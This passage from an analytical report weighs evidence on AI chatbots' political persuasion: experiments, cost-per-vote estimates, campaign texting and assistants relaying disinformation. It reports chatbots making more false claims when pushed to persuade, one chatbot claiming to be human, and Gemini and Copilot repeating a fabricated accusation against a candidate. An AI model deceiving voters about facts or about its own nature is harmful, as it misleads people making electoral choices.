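| Election | Candidate | Difference in vote choice |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 pp |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 pp |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 pp |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 pp |
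| Poland, first round | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 pp |
| Poland, first round | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 pp |
| Poland, runoff | Rafał Trzaskowski | 11.4 pp |
| Poland, runoff | Karol Nawrocki | 13.3 pp |

These differences overstate what one campaign could gain, because they combine the effect of one candidate's chatbot with the opposite effect of the rival's. In Canada, the share choosing Carney rose by 5.0 points after a conversation with the chatbot supporting him, and the share choosing Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with his. Those are still very large effects for a national election. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Waldron that the size of the shift shocked him.

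The gap between countries fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation for why campaigns usually persuade so few people. By 2024, most Americans had already heard nearly everything they would hear about Trump. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where voters had no party label to guide them. Chatbots moved strong opponents 14.8 points towards the measure and strong supporters 5.6 points away from it. The estimate for opponents is based on only 99 people, and its confidence interval runs from 6.0 to 23.7 points.

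### Chatbots against campaign videos

Comparing chatbots with ads from older studies is risky because the participants and questions were different. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested both in one survey in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Joshua Kalla also worked with Broockman on the earlier research that found such small campaign effects.

In August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents, while others discussed the idea with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. Chatbots arguing against a $15 minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the screen blank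 when the video should have played, so the researchers used an adjusted result from an earlier study.

In November, they tested newer models on the same two issues, with each chatbot arguing against the participant's view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Claude came first and Grok last on both issues.

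The chatbots had much more time than the video. In the August experiment, the median conversation lasted seven exchanges and contained 614 words from the chatbot. The video may have been more persuasive per minute. Its effect of 13.5 points also shows how easily a survey taken immediately afterwards can detect a change of opinion on a policy. Candidate ads, by contrast, hardly move voting intentions.

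### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Comparing AI with a person who can also reply is a fairer test than comparing it with a one-minute video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

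The AI persuaders were leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on facts and evidence. Their weakest human rivals were 132 ordinary survey workers. The researchers also held a three-week persuasion tournament for 1,154 survey workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete, and 87 took part.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which ten proposals to argue for and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. The best tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

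| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. No individual person seems to have matched the AI's average effect. The most persuasive person, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 points below that average.

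Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the humans catch up. They invited the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions, and 43 came. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had shifted someone's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. (Its lead before coaching was 6.0 points when the researchers compared the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment.)

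Making the AI write shorter messages and reply more slowly worked much better. It had averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and 92 seconds, it did about as well as the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

So the AI seems to have won by fitting more argument into the same conversation, rather than by arguing better line for line. That is still an advantage, because no campaign has a reason to slow its chatbot down. But the experiment's rules also slowed the humans. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied, so even a debater who had researched a topic for weeks had to write every answer from scratch. Canvassers normally talk to people face to face, where typing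 speed doesn't matter. These experiments show that AI beats canvassers at text chat, but they provide little evidence about who would do better in person.

### Is it the number of facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades people by making many factual claims that someone could check. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

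Other experiments are consistent with this. In the *Science* study, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. Lin and colleagues told some of their chatbots not to use facts or evidence. This cut the gap in candidate preference between people who talked to the two sides' chatbots from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

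This is good evidence that substance matters, but weaker evidence that the number of claims makes the AI persuasive. No experiment changed only the number of claims. Slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and made people wait. Chen and colleagues point out that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at arguing in general.

The debaters' results fit the theory less well than the 89% suggests. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by about 1.6 (54%), to roughly 4.6. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

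In the most direct challenge, Chen and colleagues compared the fact-heavy instructions from the *Science* study with a plain request to persuade. The instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. With all the models combined, the instructions made no clear difference.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for how heavily the chatbot relied on named sources, evidence and numbers. The ratings were unrelated to how far people changed their minds. People changed their minds most in conversations where the chatbot urged them to do something, such as call their state representative. The cause and effect could easily be reversed, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded.

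The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because a chatbot can make dozens of factual claims without citing any sources. But Hackenburg led both the *Science* study and the debater experiments, so an independent group's failure to find the same benefit deserves some weight. It seems likely that people change their views more when they hear more relevant arguments, and that the number of claims roughly measures how many they heard. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether every claim adds a little or whether a longer list is just more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without absorbing much of it.

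### Does it matter whether the facts are true?

In the debater experiments, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People also couldn't tell when their partner was unreliable. The share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with people's feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

The pace may be one reason, since a chatbot that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes makes one every 23 seconds, faster than almost anyone could check them. Also, no opponent or journalist was in the conversation to object. In a real campaign someone might object, but only if they saw the chat.

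Most of what the chatbots said was true. A fact-checking model rated 81% of their claims in the *Science* study as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations they studied, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Rand suspects that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

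In all three countries in the *Nature* study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Two political communication researchers stress, in a comment quoted by Nature Asia (2025), that this happened even though the chatbots were instructed to be truthful.

None of this shows that lying makes a chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of a Llama model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than the version with ordinary fact-heavy instructions. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The safer conclusion is that false claims carry no penalty for a persuader in a short private conversation, so accuracy depends on whoever builds and runs the chatbot.

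### From opinions to actions

Campaigns want votes and donations, but someone can agree with a chatbot without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to act, using a sample of 14,779 British adults. After talking to a chatbot for about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty. They counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and pressed the button.

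The chatbots raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. In the first experiment, they also led participants to give an extra 4.9% of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. Participants also clicked slightly more often in a dull task that earned money for the organisation, but this result depended on a single petition.

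The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, these estimates are very imprecise. The usual formula gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

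There is better evidence that the tactics that work best for changing opinions differ from those that work best for getting people to act. In the second experiment, a chatbot that concentrated on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A version that could choose freely among all the tactics, such as appealing to emotion or helping people plan when and how they would act, raised it by 23.7 points.

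The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. This resembles the difference between changing votes and getting supporters to vote, and it suggests that a campaign might gain more by using chatbots on its own supporters. In the *Nature* study, the American chatbots raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters of the candidate they promoted by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stated likelihood is a poor substitute for turnout records, however, and none of these experiments checked whether anyone voted. The effect on signatures may not carry over to turnout, because signing a petition takes a minute right after the conversation, while voting takes longer and may come weeks later.

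In the last of the four experiments against human experts, the AI competed to raise money for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, or about 7p per person. Claude increased them by 21.3%, or about 21p, more than three times as much. However, the canvassers again had to type, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than setting up a monthly payment.

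### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from their first three experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points.

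Two earlier follow-ups took place after about a month.

| Conversation | Time since conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on British political issues (*Science*) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chatbots on Harris and Trump (*Nature*) | just over 1 month | 26% or 34%, depending on the method |
| AI on British policy proposals | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Humans on British policy proposals | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

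The *Nature* result is the least certain of these. A month after the conversations, the gap in candidate preference between people who had talked to the Harris chatbot and people who had talked to the Trump one was 26% of its original size, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In their planned analysis, Lin and colleagues instead compared each person's change during the conversation with the same person's change a month later, and found that 34% remained. This method is more precise, but it loses some of the protection of random assignment, because someone already drifting towards Harris might have moved towards her during the conversation and kept going afterwards. Lin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because people gave their answers before and after the conversation only about eight minutes apart.

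The effects on votes were uneven too. A month later, people who had talked to the Harris chatbot were still 3.0 points more likely to choose her than people who had talked to the Trump chatbot, but the share choosing Trump no longer differed between the two groups.

If the effect kept fading at its first-month rate, with about 40% surviving each month, only 1% would be left after five months. In the September survey, 14% remained, so most of the loss probably comes early and the rest fades slowly. This comparison is rough because it involves different models and different people. A campaign would still do best to hold its conversations close to election day.

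Even the reduced effect is unusual for political persuasion. The television ads for Texas governor Rick Perry that Kalla and Broockman describe lost their whole effect within a week. An effect that lasts for months also can't come only from people telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear. But the follow-up was not part of the experiments' original plan, and it doesn't show that human persuasion fades faster. The human effect started out smaller, and the uncertainty about how much of it remained is wide enough to include a quarter of the original effect.

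Participants received another £1 bonus about four and a half months after the charity experiment, and by then neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Who was listening

All of these results come from people who had signed up for a study. The referees of the *Nature* paper pointed out that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to persuasion than a distracted or cynical voter. Within the study, the chatbots had less effect on participants in Canada who trusted AI less and on older participants in Poland.

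Participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them wary. Knowing they were talking to a machine probably made little difference by itself. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories equally well whether the researchers described it as an AI or as a human expert.

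Knowing which political side a chatbot favors may matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions, and people were harder to persuade if they saw it as politically biased. A chatbot openly run by a campaign would have this problem from the first message. Hiding the sponsor might avoid the problem but would risk a scandal.

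The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or a family doctor might be much more persuasive by text than a debating champion, and nobody has compared them with AI in this way. Each participant heard only one side, but in a close election both campaigns could run chatbots, and a voter who talked to both might end up with roughly the views she started with.

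The debater experiments differ most from a real campaign in how they got people's attention. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, and the median conversation took 14 minutes, so the participant's time alone cost about £2.80 for a typical conversation.

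## Reaching voters and counting votes

A campaign can't pay every voter to spend 14 minutes with a chatbot, so it has to get their attention. Where campaigns and researchers have published figures, roughly one contact in a hundred has led to a conversation. To estimate how many votes a chatbot would change, a forecaster therefore has to multiply the effect measured in an experiment by the number of people who would have the conversation.

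### From an effect to votes

A simple formula gives the number of votes a chatbot wins:

V = N × e × d × s

Here N is the number of people the campaign contacts, e is the engagement rate (the share of them who hold a conversation), d is the chance that a conversation switches someone's vote, and s is the share of that effect left on election day.

Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1% of them talk to its chatbot. If the chatbot persuades one in 25 of them to switch, and half of the switches last, the campaign wins 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 200 votes. If everyone talked to the chatbot, as in a survey experiment, the campaign would win 20,000 votes.

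Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the votes, but some can grow more than others. In this example, s can at most double, and even a very persuasive chatbot won't switch everyone it talks to. The engagement rate is the bottleneck because it could in principle rise a hundredfold.

Ads have the opposite problem. If viewers can't skip an ad, e is close to 1, but d is tiny. Cambridge Analytica relied mostly on ads, which appear whether or not anyone wants them. People clicked on even its most successful banner ads only 0.33% of the time, and clicking on an ad takes far less effort than discussing politics for eight minutes.

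The formula works only if d is a net figure that excludes people who would have changed their minds anyway and subtracts those whom the chatbot drives away. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, while a new voter changes it by one.

### What it costs to persuade someone

Some of the researchers who compared chatbots with campaign videos in 2026 had earlier tried to estimate the cost of reaching people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total, then estimates what each method would cost outside a survey.

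In the first experiment, some Americans watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Others discussed the idea with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot raised support for helping immigrants with college by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points. The chatbot told some people it was human and others it was an AI, but this made no detectable difference.

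The second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered the same issues: college fees, transgender people's use of public restrooms and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the ads persuaded about the same share of people, though the ads did 0.06 points better on the five-point scale.

The video and the chatbot each raised the share of people who supported the lower fees by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points a month later. Chen and colleagues used the 5-point increase to estimate costs, so their estimates already account for the effect fading.

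They then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would remain if people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube ad. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues chose 1%, which leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one viewer in 2,000. Practitioners put the price of 1,000 views at $50, or 5 cents each, so persuading one voter would cost $100.

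They assumed that the chatbot's full 5-point effect would carry over to real life. They tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot.

| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ad on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ad on Meta's platforms, offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

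The version that later appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* puts the range at $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, less than 2% of the total for the two Meta methods. Almost all of the money goes on finding someone willing to talk, so cheaper AI would hardly lower the total cost.

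The estimate makes chatbots look cheaper than ads only because it uses the answer of the most pessimistic of the 12 experts. The median answer was that ads keep 14% of their survey effect, in which case an ad would persuade about one viewer in 140, at a cost of about $7 per person persuaded. Ads would be cheaper than the cheapest chatbot method if they kept just 2.1% of that effect. Chen and colleagues had reasons to be pessimistic, since real campaigns usually have very small effects and experts tend to overestimate them. But they made no similar reduction for the chatbot, even though their transcripts suggested that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta.

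Also, a "persuaded voter" in this study is someone who changed their opinion on a policy, and votes for well-known candidates are harder to change. The *Nature* study's Harris chatbot produced a gain of 2.1 points, about 34% of which lasted a month. At the costs per conversation in the table, each lasting vote would cost roughly $335 to $515, more than the $200 per vote that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for ordinary advertising in a Senate campaign.

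Newer models should lower these costs somewhat. When Kalla's group repeated the college fees test in August 2025, chatbots raised support by 20.3 points, up from 13. If the same share of that effect lasted, persuading someone on this issue would cost $31 to $47.

Chen and colleagues concluded that ordinary ads are still much easier to scale up than chatbots. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad offering $1, and 73 of them (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, if 130 million Americans saw the ad, the chatbot would persuade about 57,000. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000.

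These numbers support the conclusion less clearly than they seem to. If YouTube ads keep 1% of their effect, the YouTube method persuades one in 2,000 people who see an ad, almost the same as the Meta method's one in 2,300. YouTube would lead by about 16 to 1 if its ads kept 14% of their effect. A political campaign would probably also get fewer replies than a university did.

### Does reach matter more than persuasiveness?

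*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) argues that reach generally deserves more attention. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as average. A widely seen message of ordinary persuasiveness will therefore usually have more influence than a very persuasive one with a typical audience.

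The results for chatbots fit this argument. David Rand says the effects in the *Nature* study were perhaps three to four times as large as those of a standard political ad (Marketplace, *Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026). That is a big improvement for political persuasion, but a campaign would lose all of it by reaching a quarter as many people.

However, the factor that varies most may not be the easiest one for a campaign to change. A campaign can't decide to go viral, and buying ten times as many views costs roughly ten times as much. A more persuasive chatbot may cost only a few extra cents per conversation. So the essay's argument is more useful for explaining why some content has had more influence than for deciding where a campaign should spend its next dollar.

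Language models could still increase reach by making more contact possible. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms and messaging services use identity checks to limit who can contact their users, and may tighten these checks as AI improves.

### A chatbot in a Wisconsin election

In April 2026, Wisconsin elected the liberal judge Chris Taylor to its Supreme Court. Defend Our Courts, a group that supported her, had hired the company Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The messages introduced a "virtual assistant" that would answer questions about the election. The group said in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%.

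In the *Nature* study, the Trump chatbot switched one person in 35 and the Harris chatbot one in 21. *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that the Trump rate counts only people who had said they would not vote for him. As a rough guide, 10,000 conversations at those rates would switch about 290 to 480 votes if none of the effect faded before election day.

Taylor won by about 20 points, which would be 200,000 votes even if only a million people had voted. The chatbot would have switched about one in 2,300 to 3,800 of the people texted, whereas Kalla and Broockman's average for campaign contact was about one in 800. Their average is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero, so the chatbot may not have done worse than ordinary contact, but nothing here suggests that it did much better.

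All of these assumptions could be wrong. The number of conversations is probably too high, because a reply may be a single word or a request to stop. At another AI texting firm, Vector Political, only 10% to 20% of people who respond exchange ten or more texts, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. If only those longer exchanges change minds, the estimate for Wisconsin falls to between 30 and 95 votes.

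But people may have acted on the first text without replying. If these texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, as Vote.org's did in 2018, they brought out 2,750 extra voters. If 60% of those voters chose Taylor, her lead grew by 550 votes, the same as if 275 voters had switched to her from her opponent. So the plain first text may have helped her about as much as the AI.

The switching rate could be too low. Less than two months before the election, most voters still didn't know whom to support, according to Joe Bachman, who cofounded Defend Our Courts. People who don't know the candidates are usually easier to persuade. At the rate in Canada and Poland, roughly one participant in ten, the Wisconsin chatbot would have switched 1,000 votes.

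But people who answer a text promoting Taylor, a liberal judge, may already like her. Some may have wanted only to know where she stood on one issue, not to discuss politics for several minutes. An undecided voter who chose Taylor would add one vote to her lead, not the two she would gain from a voter who switched from her opponent.

Some of the effect would also have faded, though probably not much. The conversations took place over less than three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. If only 34% had survived, as in the *Nature* study after a month, the chatbot would have won about 100 to 160 votes.

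Even a much closer election would have been hard to change this way. Clinton would have won Wisconsin in 2016 if 11,375 Trump voters had switched to her. To get that many switches by texting 1.1 million people, about 22% of them would have had to talk to the chatbot, assuming one switch per 21 conversations and no fading of the effect.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. NPR reported that it was about halfway there by July. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, was using AI to text voters, though he told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). His campaign saw the chatbots as another way to make voters feel that someone was listening.

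Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, gave NPR two engagement figures that are hard to reconcile. He said that 5% to 10% of people respond to the firm's texts. He also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts.

Both could be true if the firm texts each person several times. At five texts each, 2.5 million texts would reach 500,000 people, and 4% to 6% of them would have had a conversation. A forecaster who applied the 5% to 10% to the number of texts would predict 125,000 to 250,000 conversations, at least four times as many as the firm had. The Wisconsin figures count people, and fewer than 1% of them replied.

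These numbers come from firms that sell the service, and neither Convos nor Vector gave NPR evidence from a randomised trial that their conversations change votes. Some critics also have a commercial interest. Josh Justice, who told NPR that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, runs a company that sells ordinary campaign texting.

A chatbot may be more useful to a campaign for learning about voters than for persuading them. Santalucia said his firm was "listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". A campaign could learn from ten thousand replies which issues confuse or annoy voters, though the few people who answer political texts are unlikely to be typical.

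Engagement could fall as more campaigns copy the idea. A voter in Cleveland told NPR that she received up to five political texts a day and felt "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, who chairs the nonprofit Tech for Campaigns, said texting had worked until campaigns overused it, and she doubted that AI could fix a channel people already hate. Apple and other companies now filter some political texts out of people's main inbox, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

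### Do voters mind that it is AI?

If people dislike AI outreach, they might refuse to take part or think less of the campaign behind it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested both possibilities with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each person named an issue they cared about, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them. The campaign would use either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and its stated aim was either to inform or to persuade.

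People rated the AI version less acceptable on seven-point scales, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. But AI had no detectable effect on their willingness to take part (0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in Britain).

This suggests that telling people about the AI need not reduce engagement. Andrew Missey, a cofounder of Convos, told Campaigns & Elections that some voters reply more readily when they know they are texting with an AI, though he called this evidence anecdotal. An important weakness of the experiment is that people only imagined being contacted. Their average willingness was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, higher than a reply rate below 1% would suggest.

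The damage to the campaign's reputation could matter more, because it may affect people who never reply. If b is the share of people contacted who turn against the candidate because of the outreach, the formula becomes V = N × (e × d × s − b). In Wisconsin, the chatbot gained an estimated one switch for every 2,300 to 3,800 people texted. Losing votes at the same rate would have cancelled out that gain, and a loss that small would be almost impossible to detect without a very large experiment. Vote.org's texts raised turnout despite any annoyance they caused, but they didn't ask people to support a candidate.

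### The assistants people already use

A campaign doesn't need to send texts or buy ads to start conversations if voters start them themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If one voter in 50 asked an assistant about a race in a state with three million voters, that would be 60,000 conversations, six times as many as Convos reported in Wisconsin.

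This removes the limit on reach, but it also means the campaign no longer controls the conversation. An assistant that treats both candidates fairly may change many votes and still give neither side an advantage. If an assistant favoured one candidate and switched one person in every 21 to 35, about 1,700 to 2,900 people would switch across those 60,000 conversations. The company that runs the assistant has the most direct control over whether that happens. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

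Campaigns can still try to change what an assistant finds when it searches. Tim Chambers, a political consultant, told Marketplace that candidates need to appear on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, and in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that AI companies use. Run for Something, a group that helps progressives run for office, has built a system to track what chatbots say about candidates. Jordan Haines, the group's chief technology officer, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what the chatbots say.

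His main example is more modest. Chatbots seemed to have no information about a transport board election in the Denver area, so a candidate got profiles for himself and his opponents onto Ballotpedia, an election information site. This helped voters find out about the race, but it doesn't show that a candidate can make an assistant argue for him. The benefit is probably largest in small races like this, where little other information exists and voters have few firm opinions.

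Assistants can also mislead voters without anyone trying to manipulate them. In 2024, the Utah political consultant Matt Lusty asked ChatGPT whom he should vote for as a "MAGA Republican". KSL reports that it recommended a candidate on the false grounds that Trump had endorsed him. An undecided Republican could easily have acted on that answer, since Trump's endorsement matters a lot in many Republican primaries.

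On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting in the midterms began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian influence group. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, asked about it. Jessica Brandt describes the episode in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations).

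Brandt argues that chatbots helped the false claim reach a far broader audience than a social media post could. NewsGuard's test doesn't establish that, because it shows how the assistants would answer but not how many voters asked. Most people who asked whether someone had accused Talarico had presumably already heard the rumour.

Her argument about credibility is stronger. Someone who doubts a video on X may ask an assistant to check it. If the assistant repeats the video's accusation, its answer looks like independent confirmation. In the formula, the assistants may have raised d more than N.

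The chatbots were most likely to make this mistake in the first hours, before journalists had published anything that contradicted the video. Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards in September. It isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence the chatbots. They may simply have picked up what it had posted for people to see.

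## How to test a seller's or a critic's claim

Cambridge Analytica became famous for persuading voters, though it apparently never published a controlled test of whether it did. It could do so largely because the people who repeated its claims had their own reasons to like them. The same could easily happen with AI persuasion, but readers can find out how much of a claim anyone has tested by asking a few simple questions.

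### Who gains from an inflated claim

Cambridge Analytica had a financial motive to exaggerate, since a campaign will pay more for a secret science of personality than for ordinary advertising. Rinehart reports that its head of product, Matt Oczkowski, later said that "sometimes the sales pitch can be a bit inflated".

Rinehart thinks the scandal caught on because it explained a result that had stunned people. Those on the losing side could use it to explain their loss without blaming their candidate or the voters.

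Claims about Cambridge Analytica's power gave reporters a good story and the company good publicity. *How Companies Will Use Artificial Intelligence To Sell To You* (Lyons, 2017), a Fortune column, repeated a theory that "weaponized" AI had made Trump president. The theory came from a critic, the data scientist Jonathan Albright, who called the company's work social engineering on a level he had never seen before. The column repeated the company's claim about the size of its database but gave no measurement of the company's effect on anyone. It also reported that the company was now selling its methods to consumer brands, and called such technology a dream come true for marketers.

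David Karpf, who studies digital politics, argues in MediaWell's *On Digital Disinformation and Democratic Myths* (2019) that stories about "digital wizards" also appeal to people because they imply that somebody is in control. People could then expose the wizards, hire them or train to become one. Journalists had earlier told much the same story about Barack Obama's data team, but with the team as heroes.

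Nobody in this exchange had to run an experiment, and one that found no effect would have spoiled the story for all of them.

### When critics help the seller

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, argues that critics often accept a seller's account of what a technology can do and merely change the promise into a threat. He calls this "criti-hype" and discusses it in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Such criticism spreads the seller's message to people who would have distrusted an advertisement. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has also complained that academics who worry about technology prefer to study fashionable inventions that few people use yet, rather than things that already cause harm.

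Sinnreich and Gilbert's *How Data-Fueled Neurotargeting Could Kill Democracy* comes close to what Vinsel describes. They present Cambridge Analytica as a leader in finding emotionally vulnerable voters and influencing their behavior. They then ask readers to imagine the same campaign with generative AI, and they conclude that "it's almost certainly here". They don't give a measured effect for either campaign.

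There is fairly direct evidence that sellers use this kind of attention. The Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor, ran an operation called Doppelganger, which copied the websites of real newspapers and planted a fake story in each copy. The historian Thomas Rid studied about 3,000 files leaked from the agency, which he discusses in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. A promotional video for the Kremlin, its client, mentioned the exposure in the first sentence. In some reports, the agency boasted about press coverage before giving any figures on what it had done. The files don't show that the Kremlin paid more because of the coverage, but the agency clearly thought the coverage would impress its client.

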